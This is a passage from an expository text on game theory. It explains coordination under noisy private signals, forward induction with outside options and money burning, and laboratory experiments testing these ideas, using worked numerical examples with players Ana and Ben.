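When joining alone is never worthwhile, there can also be equilibria in which players join after moderately good signals but stay out after very good ones. Shadmehr and Bernhardt's *Monotone and Bounded Interval Equilibria in a Coordination Game with Information Aggregation* studies games like Ana and Ben's, in which each player has a noisy private signal of the payoff from a joint effort. One example is two officers deciding whether to attempt a coup that fails unless both act.

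For example, suppose each player's reading is either middling or high with equal probability, and the two readings agree 80 per cent of the time. The project is worth 1 if both readings are middling, 2 if they differ and 3 if both are high. A player who stays out gets 0.7. Suppose also that Ben joins only if his reading is middling.

- If Ana's reading is middling, Ben's is too with probability 0.8, and joining gives her 0.8 on average, so she joins.
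- If Ana's reading is high, Ben's is middling with probability 0.2, and joining gives her only 0.4 on average, so she stays out.

Ben reasons the same way, so this is an equilibrium. Each player stays out after a high reading because the other has probably seen one too and will also stay out. They earn 0.75 on average, compared with 2 if they always joined.

Shadmehr and Bernhardt show that an interval equilibrium exists only if there is also a better equilibrium in which players join whenever their signal is above a cutoff. In the cutoff equilibrium where players join most, they join after every signal that leads them to join in the interval equilibrium, and after others too. An interval equilibrium also requires the project to be worth more on average than staying out while the other player joins. When both players join in an interval equilibrium, their average gain is below the project's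 overall average value, whereas in a cutoff equilibrium it is above. In the example, players gain 1 when both join, and the project's average value is 2.

Players who read their signals correctly can still stay out, even with the highest readings, because each fears a mismatch with the other. Someone who saw only the outcomes might conclude that they had misread their signals. Players with the highest readings would join if, at some high project values, joining were best whatever the other player did.

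### Learning over many periods

Players who face the same project repeatedly can gather evidence before they commit. *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) studies two players who choose each period whether to invest. Investing costs c and returns 1 if the project is good and both players invest. Apart from a constant subtracted from every payoff, this is the joining game with t = 1 and s = c. The project's quality never changes, and each player receives a new private signal every period and sees what the other did.

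In a single period, investing pays off only if the project is good and the other player has also seen a good signal. When c is 0.7 and the prior odds are even, independent signals that are each right 80 per cent of the time are too weak to support investment, as they were when only one of two projects could succeed. If the signals are right 90 per cent of the time, a player with a good signal assigns probability 0.81 to both conditions holding, so investing is an equilibrium.

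Over many periods each player becomes nearly certain about the project, but is never sure how confident the other is. Basu and colleagues construct equilibria in which the players first wait long enough to accumulate strong evidence, and then each invests if confident enough. If either fails to invest, both stop investing for a set time, gather more signals and try again. If the project is good, both eventually keep investing forever, and if it is bad, they eventually stop trying. Players who care enough about the future earn nearly as much as if they had known the truth from the start.

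Fresh attempts are essential because if a single refusal ended investment, one run of misleading signals could permanently stop a good project. Learning the truth makes coordination possible but does not guarantee it, because investing is never a dominant strategy, so never investing remains an equilibrium.

These players coordinate because their evidence grows in parallel, whereas players in the email game fail to because one is always a message behind the other. When the project is good and both players have waited long enough, almost every confident player is right to think that the other is confident too.

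### When closer signals help

*Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) shows that making players' signals more correlated does not always make it easier for them to act together. In one example, two depositors each choose whether to stay with a bank or run. A depositor who runs gets 0. One who stays gets θ if the other stays and θ − 1 if the other runs, where θ, the bank's health, is 3/2, 1/2 or −1/2. The signals are accurate enough that a depositor with a good signal always stays and one with a bad signal always runs. In the largest possible run, depositors with a middling signal run too.

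Suppose the bank has a one-half chance of being middling and a one-quarter chance each of being healthy or weak. Healthy and weak banks always produce accurate readings. The table gives the chance of each pair of readings when the bank is middling, first for independent readings and then for more correlated ones.

| Readings from a middling bank | Independent | More correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 16% | 16% |
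| One good, one middling | 24% | 32% |
| One good, one bad | 24% | 16% |
| Both middling | 9% | 1% |
| One middling, one bad | 18% | 26% |
| Both bad | 9% | 9% |

Each depositor still has a middling reading 30 per cent of the time. With independent readings, a depositor with a middling reading sees a 40 per cent chance (12/30) that the other has a good reading and will stay. The other therefore runs with probability 60 per cent, so the expected payoff from staying is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and running is better. With the more correlated readings, the chance that the other has a good reading rises to 53 per cent (16/30). The expected payoff from staying is now about 0.03, so the depositor stays and the largest run is no longer an equilibrium.

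The correlation rises because fewer pairs have opposite signals. But the share of pairs with identical signals falls from 34 per cent to 26 per cent, and a player with a middling signal is less likely to face another player with one. Basak and colleagues propose a measure of similarity based on how often signals match. One set of signals is more similar than another if, whatever signal a player has seen, the other player is more likely to have seen the same one and less likely to have seen any particular different one, while each player sees each signal as often as before. In a broad class of games with two actions, they prove that signals become more similar in this sense exactly when every symmetric equilibrium survives and new ones may appear. For games in which the players share one unknown state, as in a bank run, they use a looser version that counts nearly matching signals as partial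 agreement.

So greater similarity between the readings makes more extreme outcomes possible in both directions, as the joining game with small errors shows. Suppose the two readings are identical with probability m and otherwise have independent errors. The players know m but not which case they are in. If both join at readings of k or more, a player whose reading is k expects the other to join with probability (1 + m)/2, so k can be as low as 2s/(1 + m). A player whose reading is just below k expects the other to join with probability (1 − m)/2, so k can be as high as 2s/(1 − m), but no higher than the value at which one person can succeed alone. With s at 0.7 and that value at 5, the possible cutoffs are as follows.

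| Chance of identical readings | Lowest cutoff | Highest cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 25% | 1.12 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 2.80 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 5.00 |

Closer signals help Ana and Ben join more of the projects worth joining if they are likely to settle on the lowest cutoff. If they are likely to settle on the highest, closer signals can lead them to stay out of a project worth 2.5 that they would have joined with independent errors. Basak and colleagues make the same point about banks. A regulator should want depositors' information to be more alike if it expects them to reach the best equilibrium, and less alike if it expects the worst.

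Closer signals can also hurt when one person's effort may be enough. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2024), in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, consider two people whose project is either high-quality or mediocre. Only a high-quality project can produce a good signal, but it doesn't always do so. Working costs c. If both work, they finish the project, and if only one works, they finish it with probability q. Finishing a high-quality project gives each of them a payoff of 1, even if one did no work.

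Suppose each works only after a good signal. Let P be the probability that the other also had a good signal, given that one's own was good. Working raises the chance of finishing by 1 − q if the other works and by q if the other does not, so it is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × P + q × (1 − P) ≥ c.

Suppose a high-quality project gives each person a good signal 40 per cent of the time. P is 0.4 if the signals are independent, and might be 0.8 if they are more similar.

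| Chance that one worker is enough (q) | Gain from working, P = 0.4 | Gain from working, P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If c is 0.55, people with independent signals work only when q is at least 0.75, and people with similar signals work only when q is at most about 0.42. Similar signals reassure people when q is low, because each needs the other, but tempt each to leave the work to the other when q is high. Ana and Ben don't have this temptation because their project has q equal to 0.

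Basak and colleagues extend this to protests that succeed only if enough people take part. When people have more similar information, the largest possible turnout rises against a strong regime, where success takes many people, and can fall against a weak one. They cite a study of Russian cities, which found that protests were more common where people used the same social network. They also cite an experiment in Hong Kong, in which people who learned that others would turn out were more tempted to stay at home. Their theory can fit both findings, but it was prompted by them, so they are not a test of it.

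## An outside option offered before the projects are chosen

When both players could stay out, each decided without seeing the other's decision. Now suppose Carla offers the safe task to Ana alone, before anyone chooses a project. If Ana accepts, she gets s, Ben gets some fixed amount, and the game ends. If she declines, Ben sees this, and they then choose projects as before.

Let v be 2 and s be 1.5. If we treat the choice of projects as a fresh game, in which Ana's refusal no longer matters, the players could match on either project after she refuses. So there is an equilibrium in which Ana accepts 1.5 because both players would choose B if she declined, giving her only 1.

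Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens objected to this way of thinking in 1986. Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, quote their principle that "a subgame should not be treated as a separate game", because the moves that led to it are a kind of communication. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction, which means inferring what a player will do next from an option they have just turned down.

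### The inference step by step

The argument for v = 2 and s = 1.5 goes as follows.

1. Ana could have had 1.5 for certain, and Ben knows it.
2. Ana is rational, so she declined only because she expected more than 1.5.
3. If she declines and then chooses B, she gets 1 at most. Accepting is better than this plan whatever Ben does.
4. So Ana must be about to choose A.
5. Ben's best reply is A.
6. Ana can work all this out in advance, so she declines, chooses A and gets 2.

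Steps 2 to 4 require Ben to still believe that Ana is rational after she declines the outside option. Step 6 requires Ana to trust Ben to follow the argument. She gains by declining only if he chooses A with a probability above 75 per cent (1.5/2).

Van Damme gave a more general version of the argument in 1989. A rational player who declines the option will play some Nash equilibrium of the game that follows, and declines only if that equilibrium pays more than the option. If exactly one equilibrium does, the second player can infer it from the refusal. Hauk and Hurkens find the argument compelling in most games, but show that it can fail when the only equilibrium that pays more than the option is mixed. In their example the option pays 37.5 and the mixed equilibrium pays about 37.7. The second player has three equally good replies to the first player's part of that equilibrium, and two of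 them would give the first player 25 or less. Even if the second player understands the refusal perfectly, the first player cannot count on the reply that makes declining worthwhile.

This problem does not arise for Ana and Ben. The mixed equilibrium gives each of them a lower expected payoff than either match, so it is never the only equilibrium that is better than the outside option.

### What a smaller option reveals

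If s is 0.8, Ana might sensibly decline it and then choose B, since a match on B pays 1. Let p be the probability she gives to Ben choosing A. She expects 2p from choosing A and 1 − p from choosing B, so declining is worthwhile if p is at least 0.4 or at most 0.2. If she declines, Ben can infer that p is not between 0.2 and 0.4. This rules out the mixed equilibrium, in which p is 1/3 and each player expects a payoff of 2/3, but Ben still cannot tell which match Ana expects.

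He does learn a little about which project she will choose. Suppose he thought every value of Ana's belief p equally likely. Without the option, he would expect her to choose A two thirds of the time. Once she declines 0.8, that rises to three quarters. The refusal is weak evidence for A because A is worth the risk for a wider range of beliefs than B is.

| Value of the option (v = 2) | What Ben can rule out after a refusal |
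|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Nothing |
| Between 2/3 and 1 | The mixed equilibrium |
| Between 1 and 2 | The mixed equilibrium and the match on B |
| Above 2 | Ana has no reason to decline |

For any v above 1, the boundaries are v/(1 + v), 1 and v. The number of equilibria changed at these same values when both players could stay out at the same moment.

If v is 1, the projects are equally good, and no value of s lets Ben infer which one Ana will choose. Suppose s is 0.7. Ana declines the outside option only if she is at least 70 per cent sure of Ben's choice, so Ben can infer from her refusal that she is confident of a match, but not whether she is confident of A or of B. If nothing else distinguishes the projects, Ben can only guess, and Ana should foresee this and take the 0.7. If one project has a label that stands out or a history that both players know, her refusal may lead Ben to think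 that she is relying on it, in which case the option strengthens a cue they already share.

### When Ben does not see the refusal

The argument seems to depend on Ben seeing Ana decline the option. Suppose instead that when he chooses his project, he knows she had the option but not whether she accepted it. If she accepted, he gets a fixed payoff of k.

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B |
|---|---|---|
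| **Ana accepts** | 1.5, k | 1.5, k |
| **Ana declines, then A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana declines, then B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

For Ana, accepting strictly dominates declining and then choosing B, so Ben can cross out the bottom row. In the two rows that remain, A is at least as good for him as B, and better if Ana declines. He therefore chooses A, and Ana does best to decline and choose A too, which is the same outcome as before.

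The second step uses weak dominance, which is less secure than strict dominance. If Ben were certain that Ana had accepted, B would do as well for him as A. He chooses A because there is some chance that she declined. If he sees her decline, he knows that his choice matters, which removes this weakness.

The result depends on only Ana having the outside option. When both players could stay out for 1.5, eliminating B for both left a stag hunt, in which Ben might stay out because he feared that Ana would. Here Ben cannot stay out, so only project A can give him a positive payoff.

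Kohlberg and Mertens held that a table of this kind contains everything strategically relevant about a game, so they wanted a test that does not depend on the order of moves. In the example, Ana accepts in equilibrium only if Ben would choose A with probability at most 3/4. Declining and choosing B is never a best reply to any such plan. Kohlberg and Mertens argued that a "stable" set of equilibria should survive the removal of a strategy like this. Once it is removed, only the match on A makes sense, so the equilibria in which Ana accepts fail the test.

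Stability does not always reproduce the forward-induction inference in larger games. In *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction*, van Damme argued that stability does not fully capture this inference, and Hauk and Hurkens found that no known version of stability does. They also found that Swinkels's "equilibrium evolutionarily stable" sets, a concept from evolutionary game theory, are always consistent with it.

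### When only one player gains from the inference

In the matching game, both players benefit if Ben understands the refusal, but the battle of the sexes is different. Suppose a match on A now pays Ana 3 and Ben 1, a match on B pays Ana 1 and Ben 3, and Carla offers Ana 2.

The outside option is worth 2 to Ana. If she declines it and then chooses B, she gets at most 1, so Ben should expect her to choose A. His best reply is A, which gives him 1 and Ana 3, her highest possible payoff. Ana gains from having the option even though she declines it, because without it neither player has any claim to the better payoff, and a coin toss to pick the project for both would give each an average of 2.

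Ben would prefer Ana to think that he will ignore her refusal. If she thought the chance of his choosing A was less than two-thirds, she would accept the 2. But once she has declined, if he believes that she will choose A, he would give up the 1 he could still get if he insisted on B.

### An unused chance to burn money

Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, show that a player can gain the same advantage without any outside option. In their main example, one match pays Ana 5 and Ben 1, and the other pays Ana 1 and Ben 5. Before the game, Ana may "burn" 2 units of her own payoff where Ben can see it.

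- If she burns 2 and then chooses B, she ends with −1 at most. She could have kept the 2 and chosen B, which never pays less than 0. So after burning she must be planning A, and Ben should choose A. Burning therefore guarantees her 5 − 2 = 3.
- If she does not burn, choosing B gives her 1 at most, which is less than the 3 she could have had by burning. So she must be planning A in this case too, and Ben should again choose A.

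Ana gets 5 and burns nothing. The possibility of the sacrifice is enough, provided that both players reason through both steps.

With common payoffs, the argument sometimes fails if Ana can burn only one fixed amount, b. In the matching game, she can guarantee herself v/(1 + v) by choosing A with probability 1/(1 + v), whatever Ben does. Burning b and then choosing B is therefore pointless if 1 − b is at most v/(1 + v), which means b is at least 1/(1 + v). For the second step, burning b and matching on A must give her more than matching on B without burning, so b must be below v − 1. Both conditions can hold only if v is above √2, or about 1.41. When v is 2, for example, burning 0.5 would work. In Ben-Porath and Dekel's example, the matches are worth 90 and 72, a ratio of 1.25, so no single amount works.

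Letting Ana choose among several smaller amounts to burn solves the problem. If v is 1.25 and she can burn any multiple of 0.2, she will never burn 0.8 or more, because that would leave her at most 0.45 and she can guarantee about 0.56 by burning nothing. The argument then continues from 0.6 down through the smaller amounts.

| Amount burned | Most she can get from B | What another plan guarantees | What A pays once Ben expects it |
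|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

In each row, Ana's highest possible payoff from B is less than another plan guarantees her, so Ben should expect her to choose A. Her payoff from A then becomes the guarantee for the next row. In the last row, Ana burns nothing and both choose A. Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that this argument works whenever the player who can burn has a single best outcome, that outcome is a strict equilibrium, and the steps are small enough. When v is 1, Ana has no single best outcome, so the result does not apply.

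To draw a conclusion from seeing Ana burn nothing, Ben has to follow the whole long chain of reasoning from 0.6 to 0. He needs much less reasoning to draw one from seeing her decline an option worth 1.5.

### When the other player can answer

Ben-Porath and Dekel also found a weakness that affects both outside options and burning. In the game with matches worth 5 and 1, suppose Ana has an outside option worth 2. If she declines it, forward induction favours A as usual. But suppose Ben can then burn 2.

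If he burned 2 and then chose A, he would end with −1 at most, so if he burns, Ana can infer that he will choose B. Her best reply is B, which leaves him with 5 − 2 = 3. He would get only 1 by giving way to her, so he would burn. Ana can foresee this, and she takes the outside option of 2 because she would get only 1 after declining it.

When the players' interests are opposed, the last player able to make a sacrifice has the advantage. When their interests coincide, they can still lose the benefit of a sacrifice if both can burn some of their payoff at the same time. Ben-Porath and Dekel use a stag hunt in which each player gets 9 if both make the effort and 6 if both play safe. If only one makes the effort, she gets 0 and the other gets 7. When both can burn 1.5, Ben-Porath and Dekel's procedure does not rule out the outcome in which both burn and then both play safe, because each may have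 thought that joint effort would follow only if she burned and the other did not. Carla makes her offer only to Ana, which avoids this confusion because there is only one refusal to interpret.

### Could the refusal be a mistake?

Suppose Ben fully expected Ana to accept the 1.5, but she declines. He might conclude that she pressed the wrong button or did not understand the offer. He would then have no particular reason to expect her to choose A.

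Reinhard Selten's 1975 test for equilibria treats unexpected moves roughly as mistakes, each made with a small probability and independently of what the player intends at her next move. If Ana and Ben were going to match on B, they still will after she declines the outside option by mistake. The equilibrium in which she accepts the option therefore passes Selten's test when it is applied to the game move by move.

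Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, locate the disagreement in how Ben revises his beliefs. Before the game, he may hold two beliefs about Ana:

- she is rational;
- she expects him to choose B.

If Ben believes that she is rational and that she expects B, he will expect her to accept the outside option. When she declines, he learns that at least one of these beliefs is false, but not which. If he gives up the belief that she expects B but still thinks she is rational, he will predict A. If he gives up the belief that she is rational, he may predict anything.

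Battigalli and Siniscalchi say that a player strongly believes something if the player is certain of it at the start and stays certain until the evidence contradicts it. Declining the outside option does not contradict Ana's rationality, since declining and then choosing A makes sense if she expects Ben to choose A. So if Ben strongly believes that Ana is rational, he must expect her to choose A after she declines. If Ana is also certain at the outset that Ben is rational and strongly believes that she is, she declines and they match on A.

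Ordinary belief in rationality is not enough to guarantee that the first player declines the option. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe a case in which both players are rational, both are certain of this at the start, each is certain that the other is certain, and so on without end, but the first player takes the option. She takes it because the second player would stop believing she is rational if she declined. Since she never declines, he keeps that belief, and nothing that happens shows either of them to be wrong.

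Strong belief also has no effect if the players' background assumptions already exclude every sensible reason to decline. Suppose everyone at Ana and Ben's firm assumes that no rational person turns down a safe 1.5. Ben then has no rational explanation for the refusal. Battigalli and Siniscalchi therefore derive their result from a description that includes every belief the players could hold. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) studies what the same reasoning implies when the range of beliefs may be narrower. It shows that the implications match those of directed rationalizability, an existing concept that allows restrictions on players' beliefs.

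How much the objection matters depends on the payoffs. Suppose Ben thinks there is a chance m that Ana declined by mistake, in which case she will choose B, and that otherwise she will choose A. When v is 2, he should choose A if the probability that she does is above one third, which means m must be below two thirds. In the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 3 and 1, that probability must be above three quarters, so m must be below one quarter. A modest suspicion of error is therefore enough to stop Ben from choosing A when he would rather match on B, but not when both players prefer to match on A.

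### A public signal after the refusal

Forward induction may also weaken if the players can coordinate on a signal that they both see after Ana declines. Let v be 2 and s be 1.5 again, and suppose that Carla rolls a ten-sided die in front of both players before they choose. Ana might now plan to choose B if the die shows 10 and A otherwise. If Ben does the same, she gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 on average, which is more than 1.5. Choosing B after a 10 therefore no longer shows that she is irrational, and the same is true of any other single number.

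A plan that uses B half the time could still give Ana 1.5, so Ben can now infer from her refusal only that she plans to choose A for at least five of the ten numbers, not which ones. Hauk and Hurkens report that Gul and Pearce argued in 1996 that forward induction loses its power when the game includes public signals that can take a continuous range of values. Govindan and Robson replied in 1998 that, in the example they examined, forward induction regains its power if players never use weakly dominated strategies.

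### Experiments with an option for one player

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross tested the inference in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993). One player chose between a certain payoff and a battle of the sexes with the other player. The option shifted play in the direction that forward induction predicts, but the experimenters concluded that support for the theory was only limited.

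Their doubt arose because giving one player an option also singles that player out. In the game with payoffs of 3 and 1, an option worth 0.5 should make no difference, because Ana can guarantee 0.75 without it and so would decline it whatever she expected Ben to do. Yet Cooper and colleagues found that even an option too small to matter affected play. The offer made that player's favourite match a focal point. People also coordinate better in a battle of the sexes when they are told that one player moves first, even though the other cannot see the move and the game is strategically the same as a simultaneous one. So when Ana declines an option worth 2 and the players match on her favourite project, the match may result as much from her special position as from anything Ben inferred.

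Cooper and colleagues found no such effect of special position in coordination games where both players prefer the same outcome. They concluded that players in these games lack confidence that the other will take the risk. Two-way messages had supplied that confidence in the 1992 experiment. An outside option that gives Ana a special position but leaves Ben unsure whether she will take the risk may therefore not move them to the better match.

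In *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games* (1996), Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer report that their subjects first settled on an inefficient equilibrium. The experimenters then charged a fee for playing, set so that subjects would lose money at that equilibrium, and the subjects moved to better ones.

An optional fee creates an outside option, because a player can decline to pay it. Suppose Ana and Ben can each stay out and get 0, or pay 1.2 to play the matching game with v equal to 2. A match on A then leaves each with 0.8, and a match on B leaves each with −0.2, so a player who chooses to pay must expect A. A compulsory fee lowers every payoff by the same amount, and paying it reveals nothing about a player's plans because nobody could have avoided it.

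Coordination improved in Cachon and Camerer's experiment even when the fee was compulsory. They attribute this to loss avoidance, in which people avoid choices that are certain to lose money and expect others to do the same. This weakens the evidence from studies that observe only optional fees or outside options, because better coordination after a costly choice may come from loss avoidance rather than from what players infer from the choice. That inference may still play a part when the fee is optional.

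Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) asked players about their reasoning as they played a battle of the sexes with an outside option. Many of the players who moved first understood that turning down the option could signal their plans, but did not trust the other player to understand the signal. This matches the weak point in step 6. In the game with payoffs of 3 and 1 and an option worth 2, Ana should turn down the option only if she is at least two-thirds sure that Ben will follow the argument. A player who understands forward induction should therefore still accept the option if she doubts that the other player does.

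Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) found similarly mixed results in games where a firm can invest in capacity before a rival decides whether to enter its market. They report strong evidence that forward induction affected most participants. Yet in the game where forward induction favours the rival, the established firm tended to keep the market. Players seemed to think the established firm had the advantage from the start, and forward induction was not strong enough to overturn this.

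### Experiments on burning money

The evidence is weaker for the claim that an unused chance to burn money helps. Beck and colleagues (2013) found that having the chance did not raise a player's earnings, whether or not the player used it. They were not surprised that choosing not to burn money had no effect, since drawing an inference from that choice requires several layers of reasoning about the other player's reasoning, but they were puzzled that burning it had no effect either.

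Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found that the result depended on whether they showed the game as a table or as a sequence of moves, although in theory both describe the same game. With the table, the player who could burn money gained no advantage. With the sequence of moves, that player did better, but in a way that fits a first-mover advantage rather than forward induction.

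A later experiment in Wrocław separated the two explanations more directly. After two practice stages, ninety-six students played a simplified battle of the sexes in which they divided sets of circles and squares. In the main stage, one player could first choose a version of the game that gave them one point less. In the simplest case, the player could guarantee 3 points without this sacrifice and could get at most 5 after making it, so the sacrifice made sense only for someone who expected their favourite match. In a control treatment, the player made the same choice without knowing which version gave fewer points, so the move still came first but could not reveal any intention.

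First movers gave up the point in over a third of rounds. They reached their favourite match more often than first movers in the control treatment, and more often after sacrificing a point than after keeping it. The experimenters tracked the eye movements of 16 participants. Second movers were more likely to look at whether the first mover had given up a point when the sacrifice was deliberate.

This is good evidence that people can draw the simple inference from a deliberate sacrifice, at least after practice with a game they understand. It is also evidence against the full theory of burning money, which predicts that nobody will burn any and that merely having the option will work as well as burning it.

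In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016) let players of a stag hunt pay to send a message before choosing. A costly message that included a suggestion had the intended effect on the receiver, but even a slight increase in the cost made people send it far less often. When players have common payoffs, one who can send a free message has little need to signal by giving something up.

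### When the inference points to the riskier choice

Forward induction and risk dominance both favour A in the plain matching game, but they can favour different choices when one is safe. Suppose Ana declines an outside option of 1.5. She and Ben then each choose between a joint project, which pays 2 each if both join and nothing to a player who joins alone, and a small task that pays 1.2 whatever the other does. Declining and then doing the small task pays Ana less than accepting, so Ben should expect her to join. But joining is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 60 per cent confident that the other will join, so the small task is risk-dominant. Players who expect each other to choose the small task after a refusal will predict that Ana accepts the 1.5.

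Balkenborg and Nagel (2016) tested a game with an outside option in which the two principles conflict in this way. Forward induction, in the form of Kohlberg and Mertens's stability, gave a different prediction from Harsanyi and Selten's theory, which first predicts the risk-dominant equilibrium in the later game and then works back to the option. The data fitted Harsanyi and Selten's prediction much better.

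Their result does not prove that the subjects reasoned about risk. Nagel and Balkenborg also considered theories in which people care about fairness, and found that these allow many equilibria, some of which seem to require too many levels of reasoning. Learning from simple starting beliefs could also explain their data, but it did not explain data from closely related experiments. Whatever the cause, a player in Ana's position who declined the option in that game would have been relying on the other player to infer her plan, and few people made that inference.
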